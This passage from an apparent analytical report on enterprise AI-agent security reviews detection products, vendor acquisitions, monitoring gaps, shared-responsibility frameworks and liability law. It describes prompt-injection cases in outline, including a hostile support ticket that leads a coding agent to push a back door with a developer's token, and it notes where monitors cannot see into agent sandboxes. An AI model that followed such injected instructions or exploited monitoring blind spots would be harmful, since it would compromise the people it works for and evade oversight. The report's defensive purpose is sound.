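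The researchers ran the scanner offline with its built-in text patterns, so the test gives little evidence about a setup that adds a language model. The scanner also reads only the list of tools that a server advertises, and some of their tampering changed only the server's code. They also tested an off-the-shelf rule engine that watches operating system activity, which raised too many alarms rather than too few. Their own trained detectors did better than both, but they had built them for the same kind of data.

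Other papers compare products by the threats they address. *MCP-38* (2026) lists 38 threats to MCP systems and checks five security tools against them. No tool covers more than four threats, and the five together cover ten. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026) finds that none of 12 defences covers more than 34% of the threats on its list. The least defended threat is data leaking from one tool server to another. A tool counted as covering a threat may still fail to stop it. Both papers date from the spring, and products in this market change within months.

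Claims about agents' built-in protections are also hard to check. Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* (2026) describes an assessment of 100 agents in which 83% of the claimed defences had not been independently verified. The assessment also found that 38% of the agents finish irreversible actions before monitoring could plausibly react, so a product that only raises alarms would respond too late. The article credits independent researchers, but Adversa AI's *AIRQ* (2026) shows that Adversa, which sells attack testing and runtime protection for agents, led the project.

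Better tests may be coming. The testing company NSS Labs and the equipment maker Keysight have announced independent trials of AI protection products that include misuse of an agent's tools, according to Inside Cybersecurity's *NSS Labs issues whitepapers on enterprise AI governance, launches testing initiative*. In late November, Agent Security Index still marked its lab tests as pending for the runtime products it described. Until results appear, a buyer can run a small trial in an isolated environment with known malicious skills and its own legitimate ones. The legitimate skills matter as much because they show how many false alarms staff would have to handle.

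### The start-ups change hands

Large security companies have bought many of the start-ups in this market. The table lists deals from 2025 and 2026 that bear on agents.

| Buyer | Start-up | What the start-up does | Stage of the deal | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palo Alto Networks | Protect AI | Protects AI models and applications | Bought in 2025 | $650 million |
| CrowdStrike | Pangea | Detects attacks on AI systems | Bought in 2025 | $260 million |
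| Palo Alto Networks | Koi | Controls software and agents on staff computers | Completed April 14, 2026 | Reportedly over $400 million |
| Palo Alto Networks | Portkey | Runs an AI gateway | Completed May 29, 2026 | Not in the announcement |
| Upwind | Aegis | Detects attacks that involve agents | Announced September 2026 | Estimated at $30 million |
| CrowdStrike | Fiddler AI | Records and explains what agents do | Announced November 3, 2026 | Reportedly $400 million |
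| CrowdStrike | Dreadnode | Attacks agents to find their flaws | Announced November 3, 2026 | Reportedly $95 million |
| F5 | Zenity | Learns what each agent should do and sets limits | Announced December 3, 2026 | About $700 million |

Palo Alto Networks announced that it had completed its purchases of Koi and Portkey (Palo Alto Networks, 2026; Palo Alto Networks, 2026). The 2025 prices come from Forrester's *Securing AI’s M&A Feeding Frenzy Is On*, and the estimate for Koi comes from Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybersecurity M&A Roundup*. The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike buys Fiddler, Dreadnode for reported $495M* (2026) repeats press estimates for CrowdStrike's two November deals. Check Point also bought Lakera, which filters prompts. Model makers are buying security companies too, and Anthropic agreed in October to buy Opaque Systems, which protects sensitive data while AI software processes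 it (Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybersecurity M&A Roundup*, 2026).

In explaining their acquisitions, buyers have effectively acknowledged that controls at one point aren't enough. F5's MacVittie had argued that the tool layer was the one enforceable boundary. But when F5 announced the Zenity deal, its product chief, Kunal Anand, wrote that inspecting traffic was "necessary but no longer sufficient" (Otto 2026, *F5 to buy AI agent security firm Zenity for about $700 million*). His example is a calendar invitation with a hidden instruction. The agent has permission for every step it then takes, so detecting the attack requires information about what the agent was supposed to be doing. Zenity has that information, but it can enforce limits only as far as each agent platform allows.

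CrowdStrike moved in the same direction within two months. At Falcon Guardian's launch, the company called the endpoint "the only enforcement point with complete execution visibility". In November its president, Michael Sentonas, said that "one control point isn't enough". Later that month CrowdStrike agreed to buy the network security company Zscaler for about $43.9 billion. CIOL's *CrowdStrike Agrees to Buy Zscaler for $43.9 Billion to Secure AI Agents* gives an example of how the two companies fit together. When an agent on a laptop connects directly to a cloud application, CrowdStrike can see what the agent does on the laptop, and Zscaler can refuse the connection.

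Acquisition prices reflect what buyers expect customers to want, and they are weak evidence of how well a product works. Globes' *Upwind acquires Israeli AI security startup Aegis* (2026) reports that Aegis was nine months old and had no customers or revenue. For enterprises, the deals mainly mean that a specialist product may soon become part of a larger suite. Palo Alto Networks says it will keep selling Koi's product separately, but customers of any start-up should ask for the same promise in their contracts.

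The deals also affect the evidence on attacks. Koi counted the ClawHavoc skills and Zenity found Karli's when both were small companies with a reason to publicise the danger. Both now have, or soon will have, owners that sell a complete remedy.

### When isolation shuts out the monitor

Two good security measures conflict in Claude Cowork, because the virtual machine that contains the agent also shuts out endpoint software. Enterprise security teams raised this with Anthropic, since a company that must monitor all its computers for compliance had a monitoring gap wherever an employee used Cowork.

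Anthropic first offered logs. It says Cowork can send a company's own monitoring system a record of prompts, model responses, tool use and errors. The security team at Elastic, which sells search and monitoring software, built such a system for its own staff's use of Claude Code and Cowork. Investigators can use the logs to see why the agent ran a script, which endpoint software can't show. But the harness writes the logs, so they may not show which files the script opened.

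On November 3, 2026, CrowdStrike (2026) announced that customers can now run its sensor inside Cowork's virtual machine on Windows and Mac, after Anthropic changed Cowork to allow it. Because the sensor runs on the same machine as the code it monitors, a program that took full control of the virtual machine might be able to disable the sensor. A monitor outside the virtual machine would be safer from tampering, but it would again be unable to detect what happens inside.

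Cowork's work now happens in three places, and each has a different blind spot. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview* sets out the arrangement:

- In local sessions, the agent's main loop and any local tool servers run directly on the computer, where ordinary endpoint software can watch them.
- Code that the agent writes or runs locally stays in the virtual machine, which is closed unless the customer has a product like CrowdStrike's inside it.
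- Cloud sessions, now the default, run on Anthropic's servers, and no software on the customer's computers can observe them.

The cloud sessions are the hardest to monitor, but they expose the company's machines the least. By default they can't reach its private network, and local tool servers don't run in them. Enterprise organisations' sessions start with no network access. The company gives up direct monitoring of the agent and relies on Anthropic's limits and logs. That may work better for an office worker who summarises documents than for a bank whose regulator expects a live record from every machine.

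### What buyers say they can see

Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* reports on a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers published in October 2026. In it, 84% said they could see how AI systems access data, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. At least 35%, or about 385 respondents, therefore claimed visibility into data access without saying they could audit every action. Investigators need a full audit trail to reconstruct what a particular agent did.

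Respondents also named their two main controls for AI. Guardrails built into the AI ranked near the top. Explicitly defining what an agent may do came last, chosen by a quarter of respondents, although most agreed that limiting access matters more than predicting every threat. Each could name only two controls, so some of the other three quarters may well define permissions too. The article names no sponsor, but its outside commentator, Raghu Nandakumara, works for Illumio, which sells software that limits connections between systems.

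Another survey, from April 2026, found a similar gap. IT Brief UK's *Unknown AI agents plague 82% of enterprises, survey finds* (2026) reports that the Cloud Security Alliance surveyed 418 IT and security professionals, with funding from Token Security, which sells identity protection for agents. Of the respondents, 68% were highly confident in their visibility and 82% had found a previously unknown agent in the past year, so at least half were confident and had still found one. The discoveries aren't all bad news, since a company with good tools will find more unknown agents than one that never looks.

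In the same Cloud Security Alliance survey, when an agent exceeds its scope, 38% of organisations require a person to approve the action, 24% require only a log entry, and 11% block it automatically.

Both surveys also report that most organisations had a security problem with AI, 75% in the first and 65% in the second. The 75% includes warning signs as well as actual incidents, and many of the cases involved agents that connected to a system without approval or opened data they shouldn't have seen. Neither figure measures how often organisations were attacked through skills or tool servers.

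### A programme that a company could run

Sellers disagree about where a company should start. Okta, which sells login software, argues in *AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026) that every organisation should know where its agents are, what they can connect to and what they can do. Nandakumara would skip the complete inventory and start with the one agent that can reach data the company can't risk losing, limiting it to the three or four things it needs to do. That reduces harm sooner, but the company still needs an inventory afterwards, because when a registry removes a malicious skill, the company has to know who installed it. The inventory should list agents, skills and tool servers, with versions for the skills and servers.

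The next part is a list of approved skills and plugins. On Claude's Team and Enterprise plans, an owner can run a private plugin marketplace from the company's own code repository and set an installation preference for each plugin. Harmonic Security's *Securing Claude Cowork* warns that the Enterprise plan's scanning of skills and plugins is off by default. A reviewer can copy an approved skill into the private marketplace at a fixed version, so that employees don't receive its author's later changes before someone reviews them.

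Reviews have to be quick, or people will go around them. In a survey of US and British employees that the security company BlackFog commissioned, 49% used AI tools their employer hadn't approved (Stojan, 2026, *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?*).

Administrators can enforce the list through managed settings. They can use their device-management software to turn off local tool servers or desktop extensions in Claude's desktop app. They can also require fresh approval for each sensitive tool call in cloud sessions by removing the "always allow" option. According to Geordie's *Six Practical Security and Governance Steps for Adopting Claude Cowork*, the device setting for extensions overrides the list of approved extensions, so a company that wants to allow a few must leave extensions switched on and control them through the list. Neither device setting is meant to control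 skills, which the company has to manage through its marketplace.

For credentials, Noma suggests asking whether the agent runs under a shared identity or one tied to a user, whether its access fits the task, and whether that access expires. Many companies would struggle with the first question. A Cloud Security Alliance research note cited by Stojan reports that 43% of organisations use shared accounts for agents and 31% let agents act under a person's identity. The note is AI-assisted and draws on vendor-sponsored surveys, so the percentages are rough. In the expense claim example, an agent with suitably limited access would have its own identity and could read one folder of receipts and submit claims, but not approve them.

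A company also needs to practise taking access away. It can plant a harmless skill on a few computers, declare it malicious and time the response:

1. The team uses the inventory to find every computer and account that has the skill.
2. It removes the skill from the marketplace and from each computer, then starts an agent to check that the skill no longer loads.
3. It stops running sessions and cancels the agents' tokens.
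4. It replaces every login key the skill could have read, including keys that had nothing to do with the agent.
5. It searches the network logs for uploads to an address chosen for the exercise.

The fourth step is likely to take longest, because malware like Karli's collects many kinds of keys at once. Buying a kill switch doesn't replace the exercise. CrowdStrike's version stops agents at its gateway first and will do so at the endpoint later, so for now it may miss an agent whose traffic takes another route. In the Cloud Security Alliance survey, only 21% of respondents had a formal process for retiring agents (BriefGlance's *AI Agent 'Retirement Debt' Threatens Enterprise Security, CSA Survey Finds*).

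### Who owns it inside the company

Nandakumara would make the business leader who approved the agent's use responsible for the outcome. The chief information security officer (CISO) would be responsible for limiting what the agent can reach and do, and for how quickly someone can stop it. This split is sensible because a security team can't judge whether an agent should be paying invoices.

It works less well for the agents that carry the most risk. Eugene Neelou, who leads the AIRQ project, told Help Net Security that coding agents and agents that operate a whole computer have the widest exposure and the weakest defences, and that employees usually adopt them without going through procurement. No business leader approved their use, so nobody is responsible for the outcome unless the company assigns someone afterwards. The same is true of a skill that a developer installed with a single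 command.

The CISO may also lack the authority to impose the limits. In a survey of 662 CISOs that Stojan cites, 64% reported to IT leadership. If the CISO wants to slow the adoption of agents, the decision may then rest with IT leaders who want staff to adopt them quickly.

When a team requests a third-party skill or tool server, the company could name that team as the component's owner. The security team would review the component and could withdraw it immediately without the owner's consent, while IT would manage its settings and removal. If the owner left and nobody took over, the component would come off the approved list. Jai Dargan, chief executive of the identity company Hydden, recommends recording, as each change happens, who created an agent and who authorised its access, in a log the agent can't alter. Otherwise, a hijacked agent that can edit its own permissions could also edit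 the record of who granted them.

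## Who answers for an attack that gets through?

Investigators can use a log of who authorised an agent to identify a person inside the company, but the log doesn't determine who should bear the loss when the agent's maker, the operator of a tool server or the author of a free skill was partly at fault. Cloud providers had to divide security duties with their customers years ago, and most published schemes for agents start from that division.

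### The cloud model and where it strains

Under shared responsibility, the provider and the customer each secure the parts they control. *Security in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, repeats the usual formula that AWS is responsible for security "of" the cloud, meaning its infrastructure, and the customer is responsible for security "in" the cloud.

The customer's share of responsibility depends on what it rents. With infrastructure as a service (IaaS), it rents bare machines and secures nearly everything that runs on them. With platform as a service (PaaS), the provider also looks after the operating system, and the customer looks after its own application. With software as a service (SaaS), the provider runs the whole application and the customer decides who can use it and how to configure it, according to Microsoft's *Describe the shared responsibility model*.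 Microsoft says the customer is always responsible for its data, devices, accounts and access rights.

These rules are easy to apply to most cloud incidents. A company is at fault if it leaves a storage folder open to the public, and AWS is at fault if one customer can break into another's machine. When a customer copies data from AWS to Salesforce, according to the Italian technology site TecnoAndroid, each provider answers for its own infrastructure while it holds the data, and the customer answers for the decision to copy it.

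With an agent, it may be unclear whether the customer made the decision. A hijacked agent sends requests with a valid login and sufficient permissions, so to every system that receives them, they look like the customer's own permitted actions. The instruction may have come from a stranger, passed through one company's tool server, and fooled a model made by another. Dave Vellante and Krista Case, in SiliconANGLE's *Beyond shared responsibility* (2026), argue that the cloud model divided duties by layer of infrastructure, while agents spread authority along a chain of companies. They want any new model to establish who can act, who can stop the action, who can prove what happened and who pays. Existing frameworks deal mostly with the first two.

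### Five frameworks

Microsoft divides AI systems into a platform layer, an application layer that includes plugins, and a usage layer. For its Copilot products, which are SaaS, Microsoft is responsible for the whole application layer, including governing plugins. On its Azure AI platform, Microsoft and the customer share duties such as integration. Customers are responsible for the usage layer, which includes identity and access. According to TecnoAndroid, they also remain responsible for what an agent does, whichever of the three types of service they use.

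AWS had no published responsibility model for AI in May 2026, and its documentation for AgentCore, a service for hosting agents, relies on the general cloud model. On its security blog, AWS gives more specific advice, telling organisations to enforce security with fixed controls outside the agent's reasoning. TecnoAndroid reads the guidance as making whoever assembles the system ultimately responsible for its behaviour and permissions.

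Anthropic divides an agent into four parts (model, harness, tools and environment) but doesn't list who is responsible for each. It describes its own work on the model and its monitoring of live traffic, and asks customers to think carefully about the tools, data, permissions and environments they give an agent. It concludes that security depends on "choices made by every party involved", which is true but doesn't help two parties in a dispute. Anthropic has been more precise about identity. The Cipher Brief's *AI Agents Need Accountability That Travels With Them* reports that Anthropic's zero-trust framework calls for each running agent to have a unique, cryptographically based identifier that appears in logs and that a company can revoke.

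The Cloud Security Alliance's *Agent Shared Security and Safety Responsibility Model (Agent 3SRM)* (2026) starts from an existing catalogue of 247 control objectives, divided among cloud providers, model providers, orchestration providers, application providers and customers. It maps them onto a ten-layer design for agents and adds one new role, the Agent Owner. The owner is ultimately accountable for everything the agent does and can't delegate that accountability, even when the agent hands work to other agents.

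The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) is an industry group whose partners include Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic. CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026) assigns responsibility in the most detail. Its governing principle is that each component should have exactly one accountable party, and its tables separate the party accountable for a result from the parties that do the work or support it.

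For controls on tool execution, however, CoSAI gives "primary responsibility" to agent framework providers and "supporting responsibility" to application developers. Another CoSAI table makes application developers accountable for plugins and data connections, with framework providers in support. These assignments can be compatible if the framework provider builds the mechanism that checks tool calls and the developer decides which tools to connect, but they are hard to reconcile when a hostile tool exploits both a weak mechanism and a careless connection.

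Microsoft's documentation for its own Agent Framework instead gives application developers the ultimate responsibility for secure data flows, including input checks and tool settings, according to a blog post that summarises it, *Ensuring Agent Safety in AI Development* (2026). The post describes the framework as supplying foundational tools. So a developer who uses a framework from a CoSAI partner can't assume that the partner accepts the duty CoSAI assigns to it.

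| Framework | Safety of tool execution | The agent's identity | The agent's behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Microsoft for Copilot; shared on Azure AI; the customer on rented machines | The customer | The customer |
| AWS | Whoever builds the agent, with controls outside the model | The customer, using AWS's services | Whoever builds the agent |
| Anthropic | Spread over all four parts; customers choose tools and permissions | Each agent should have its own; no owner assigned | No single owner |
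| Cloud Security Alliance | Divided by control among five roles | Divided by control among five roles | The Agent Owner |
| CoSAI | Framework provider first, application developer in support | The organisation is accountable; the cloud platform does the work | Depends on the agent's autonomy |

CoSAI's last entry is based on a scale from L0, where the agent only supplies information, to L5, where it makes decisions across several domains and people review them afterwards. At L0 and L1, the user or the organisation is accountable because a person starts each action. At L2 and L3, where a person approves the plan or supervises the work, the application developer is accountable. At L4 and L5, the framework provider and the application developer share accountability, while the organisation remains accountable for the limits it set. This sharing contradicts the rule of one accountable party for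 the agents that people supervise least.

### One hostile ticket

Suppose a developer has connected a coding agent to the company's support tickets through a tool server. A stranger files a ticket with hidden instructions. When the developer asks the agent to investigate the ticket, the agent follows the instructions, adds a back door to the company's software and uploads the change to GitHub with the developer's access token.

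TecnoAndroid works through a case like this and finds that no supplier sees the whole attack:

| Party | What it can see | What it can't see |
|---|---|---|
| The harness | The developer's request, the ticket's text and the command that pushes the code | Whether the company wanted the change |
| The tool server | A valid token and a request to read a ticket | What the agent did after reading it |
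| The code host | The changed code, arriving under the developer's token | The ticket, or the fact that an agent acted on it |

The harness has the best chance of stopping the attack. Claude Code, for instance, screens tool results. The operator of the tool server could look for suspicious instructions in tickets, but customers also have good reasons to include error messages and commands. GitHub accepts any push with a valid token unless the company has set a rule protecting the main branch, the official copy of the code. By default, the rule doesn't apply to administrators, so an agent using an administrator's token could still push to that branch.

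Under Microsoft's scheme, responsibility depends on where the tool server came from. If it is part of a Copilot product, Microsoft governs it. If a developer added it, the developer's company is probably responsible for the connection. The company is responsible for the token in either case.

AWS's advice also implies that the company is responsible, though here the reason is that it could have put a fixed control between the agent and its code. Developers choose which identity an agent uses on their own machines, and AWS warns that they often give it broad credentials designed for people, who would stop and think before using them.

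Something went wrong in each of Anthropic's four parts. The model followed the ticket, the harness let the push through, the tool delivered a stranger's text, and the environment held a powerful token. This is a useful checklist for repairs, but it doesn't rank the failures.

Under Agent 3SRM, the Agent Owner is responsible for the push even if the harness was badly made. The company would have to name that owner beforehand, and many haven't. In a Cloud Security Alliance survey of 228 professionals, reported in Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026), 15% were unsure who would be responsible for an agent's unwanted action.

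CoSAI lists Claude and GitHub Copilot as examples of AI delivered as a service. For such products, one of its tables makes the application's developer responsible for the state of any documents the system retrieves. A ticket fetched through a tool server seems to count as a retrieved document, so the agent's maker would be responsible for the hostile text in it. Yet according to TecnoAndroid, the makers of these agents put the responsibility on the user, both in their interfaces and in their terms. The maker could reply that the company's developer built this particular application by connecting the ticket system, and CoSAI's definition of an application developer is loose enough to allow that.

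The sources come closest to agreeing on the company's responsibility for identity. Microsoft and CoSAI leave the company accountable for access, and AWS and Anthropic expect it to limit what the agent can do. This is sensible because only the company can decide that a support investigation never needs permission to change the official code.

Giving the agent a separate identity doesn't always help. Many agents act on behalf of a user, and Microsoft explains that such an agent works with that user's credentials and permissions. TecnoAndroid reports that Microsoft's system then attributes risky activity to the user, and that an access policy written for the agent doesn't cover requests made on the user's behalf. In the ticket case, the company's records might show only that its developer had uploaded a back door.

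The frameworks barely cover the other outsiders. None of CoSAI's eight roles describes a volunteer who publishes a free skill, or the registry that lists it. Frontier Model Forum names and defines "tooling and harness providers" among the parties that share responsibility. It lists duties for model developers and for the companies that deploy agents, but none for these providers.

CoSAI traces a similar attack on a customer-service chatbot and identifies four accountable parties, one for each failed control. It presents this as an advantage, because each party can repair its own layer instead of arguing about fault. That may be right for repairs, but CoSAI leaves compensation to regulation, contracts and the policies of the organisations involved.

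### Contracts and courts

The company in the ticket case has contracts with the agent's maker, the ticket system's operator and the code host. Atlassian, which makes the widely used ticket system Jira, treats using MCP clients with its products as the customer's choice, according to TecnoAndroid. Standard terms for business software also usually cap what the vendor owes, often at about a year's fees. Unless the company negotiated better terms, it bears most of the loss.

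CoSAI recommends that customers of the most autonomous agents require accountability clauses from the provider. Large customers may get them, but a small firm that buys its subscriptions online has to accept the standard terms.

Free skills come with even less. Many open-source authors use the MIT licence, which supplies software "as is" and disclaims liability for damage. Such a disclaimer won't normally cover deliberate theft, so a victim could still sue an author who stole data, but someone would first have to find the person behind an account like Karli's.

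Courts have said little about hijacked agents, and the most-cited ruling concerns a chatbot that nobody had attacked. In 2024 the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, which handles small claims, ordered Air Canada to pay a customer after its chatbot gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. The total was $812.02, according to CoSAI. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but it suggests that a company will be held responsible to its customers for what its agent tells them. It is much less help to a company that wants to recover its own loss from a supplier.

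Since January 1, 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants from escaping liability by arguing that an AI system acted autonomously, as Mondaq's *When AI Agents Misbehave* explains. The law covers defendants who developed, modified or used the AI, so it doesn't favour vendors over their customers. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or argue that others were at fault. In the ticket case, the agent's maker could blame the stranger or the company's broad token, but couldn't escape liability by arguing that the model acted on its own.

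Vendors can be sued over what their software does, so Raghu Nandakumara of Illumio goes too far in the rule he draws from regulators and courts. He told Help Net Security that "the vendor is never the answer" and that the organisation that switched on the agent owns what it does. Mondaq describes a federal case in California against Workday, which sells hiring software that allegedly discriminated against older applicants. The court has let applicants proceed as a group, though it hasn't decided whether Workday broke the law.

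Legal experts cited in Infosecurity Magazine's *The CISO's New Liability Problem* say future cases will probably depend on whether a defendant took reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm. Prompt injection is now foreseeable, so a company would struggle to explain why its agent held an administrator's token, and a vendor would struggle to explain a dialog that hid part of a tool call. The voluntary frameworks may matter more here than intended, because a lawyer can ask why a defendant ignored them. CoSAI, for instance, expects companies with highly autonomous agents to test their kill switches every month or after each deployment.

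### European law on products

The European Union has two laws that could put duties on the makers of agents and tools regardless of their contracts, though neither was written with skills in mind.

| Law | Applies from | What it does | Free skills by volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product Liability Directive | Products placed on the market after December 9, 2026 | Lets injured people claim compensation for defective products, including software | Not covered if open source and supplied outside commercial activity |
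| Cyber Resilience Act, reporting duties | September 11, 2026 | Requires manufacturers to report flaws that attackers are exploiting, and severe incidents | Not covered if open source and not commercial |
| Cyber Resilience Act, main duties | December 11, 2027 | Requires secure design, secure default settings and security updates | Not covered if open source and not commercial |

The EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly makes software a product, and member states must write it into national law. A claimant has to prove a defect, damage and a link between them, but not negligence. A manufacturer can't reduce its liability by showing that a third party, such as a hacker, contributed to the harm.

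Even so, the directive would cover few of the documented attacks. Only individuals can claim, and they can claim for data only if they don't use it for professional purposes. The company with the back door in its code would get nothing. The directive covers the destruction or corruption of data, but a loss of privacy or money alone isn't enough. A home user whose files a hostile skill destroyed might have a claim, but Karli's program copied login keys and left the originals in place.

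The directive's recitals, the explanatory text at the front, exclude information from the definition of a product and give the contents of e-books as an example. A skill with a script looks like software, but one that is only a page of instructions might count as information, even though it can cause the same harm. The Cyber Resilience Act has a similar gap, because it defines software as computer code.

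The exemption for volunteers has limits too. Someone who publishes a skill as a hobby is outside both laws, but a company that gives away a skill to bring customers to its paid service is probably acting commercially. If a manufacturer builds a volunteer's open-source component into its own commercial product, the manufacturer can be liable for a defect in that component, but the volunteer can't. The Cyber Resilience Act also requires manufacturers to check the free components they use. That duty would cover a vendor that ships an agent with community skills included, but not clearly one whose users add the skills themselves. Under the Act's recitals, hosting software on an open repository doesn't by itself put it on the market, and many registries could rely on that.

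The Cyber Resilience Act therefore mainly affects the harness. An agent that runs on the customer's computer is a product with digital elements, so its maker will have to ship it with secure default settings from December 2027. Services that run entirely on the vendor's servers generally fall outside the Act.

The reporting duty already applies. When a manufacturer learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product, it has 24 hours to send a first warning to the authorities and 72 hours to send a fuller notice. A flaw that only researchers have exploited doesn't trigger the duty. The Act defines "vulnerability" broadly as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit, but it isn't settled whether that includes a model's tendency to obey a hostile ticket. Vendors have declined some reports of this kind, saying the product worked as designed, but a regulator might not accept that reason.

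### What governments advise

Government advice is mostly addressed to the companies that use agents. In the spring of 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber centre, two American agencies and the national cyber agencies of Britain, Canada and New Zealand issued joint guidance on adopting agentic AI. They told organisations to begin with low-risk tasks, avoid giving agents broad access, and expect unpredictable behaviour. They also treated accountability as a separate risk, because an agent's decisions can be hard to trace. The guidance isn't binding, and it puts the burden of caution on buyers. That makes sense while the agencies can't yet recommend products that resist these attacks, but it gives vendors little reason to change.

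NIST has concentrated on identity. In February 2026 its cybersecurity centre proposed a project on how companies should identify software agents and authorise what they do. It asked how an agent can prove that it acts for a particular person, and how a log can tie an action back to both. Good answers would fix the worst gap in the ticket case, where the code host can identify only the developer, and would help establish who did what, though not who should pay.

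Financial regulators go further within their own industry. Nandakumara says that British regulators, through the senior managers regime, and Australia's regulator, APRA, both expect a named person to be accountable for the results of AI. Such rules give a bank a reason to demand better logs from its suppliers, since its named manager will need them.

### More duty on platforms, or on deployers?

The main argument for holding platforms responsible, meaning the companies that supply the model, harness or registry, is that they are better placed to find and fix weaknesses. A harness maker can fix an approval dialog once for all its users. Otherwise each customer has to find the weakness and work around it, and most have no security team that studies agents. PointGuard AI's *Debating AI Security Shared Responsibility While the House is On Fire* calls the vendors' reliance on human approval "responsibility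 deflection", because customers have to make up for unsafe defaults. PointGuard sells protection for AI systems, so it benefits from this complaint, but the complaint is consistent with Claude Code users approving 93% of permission prompts.

Microsoft's threat report, quoted in Mondaq's *Every AI Agent In Your Enterprise Needs A Human*, also warns that too much reliance on human review is "a systemic risk", because the system under review often decides when to ask for it. The same report demands that a human answer for every agent. Because a hijacked agent would have no reason to ask for review, that person needs a way to step in that doesn't depend on the agent.

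The strongest argument for leaving the duty with deployers is that only they know what an agent is supposed to do. An agent that deletes files from a shared drive may be under attack or doing its job, and, as TecnoAndroid points out, the model's maker can't tell which. Deployers also decide how much an attacker can gain. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are AI companies, argues that a failure does more damage the more trust and permissions the user has granted. If platforms had to pay for every hijacked agent, they would probably restrict third-party tools to a short list of approved partners and exclude volunteers first.

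Each argument is sound for different decisions, so duties could be divided by decision. The platform chooses what the approval dialog shows, whether the sandbox is on by default, and whether an agent can rewrite its own settings. The deployer chooses the agent's token, the connected tools and the rules on its code. The platform would then answer for an approval dialog that hides an input field, as in Invariant Labs' demonstration, and the deployer would answer for giving an administrator's token to an agent that reads strangers' tickets.

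Responsibility for resisting prompt injection is harder to assign. Only the model's maker can improve the model's resistance, but no maker can promise that it will stop every attack, and customers can't judge how good it is. Anthropic itself says there is no rigorous, standardised way to compare agents' resistance, and suggests that NIST maintain shared benchmarks. With such benchmarks, a contract or a regulator could require a minimum level of resistance, and a maker whose model fell below it would be responsible for the shortfall. Until then, a maker can describe almost any successful injection as a known limitation.

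Deployers don't have to wait for that. In the ticket case, the company can change GitHub's setting so that the rule on the main branch also covers administrators. A hijacked agent could then propose the back door but couldn't merge it into the official code without a person's review. GitHub could protect far more companies by making that setting the default.
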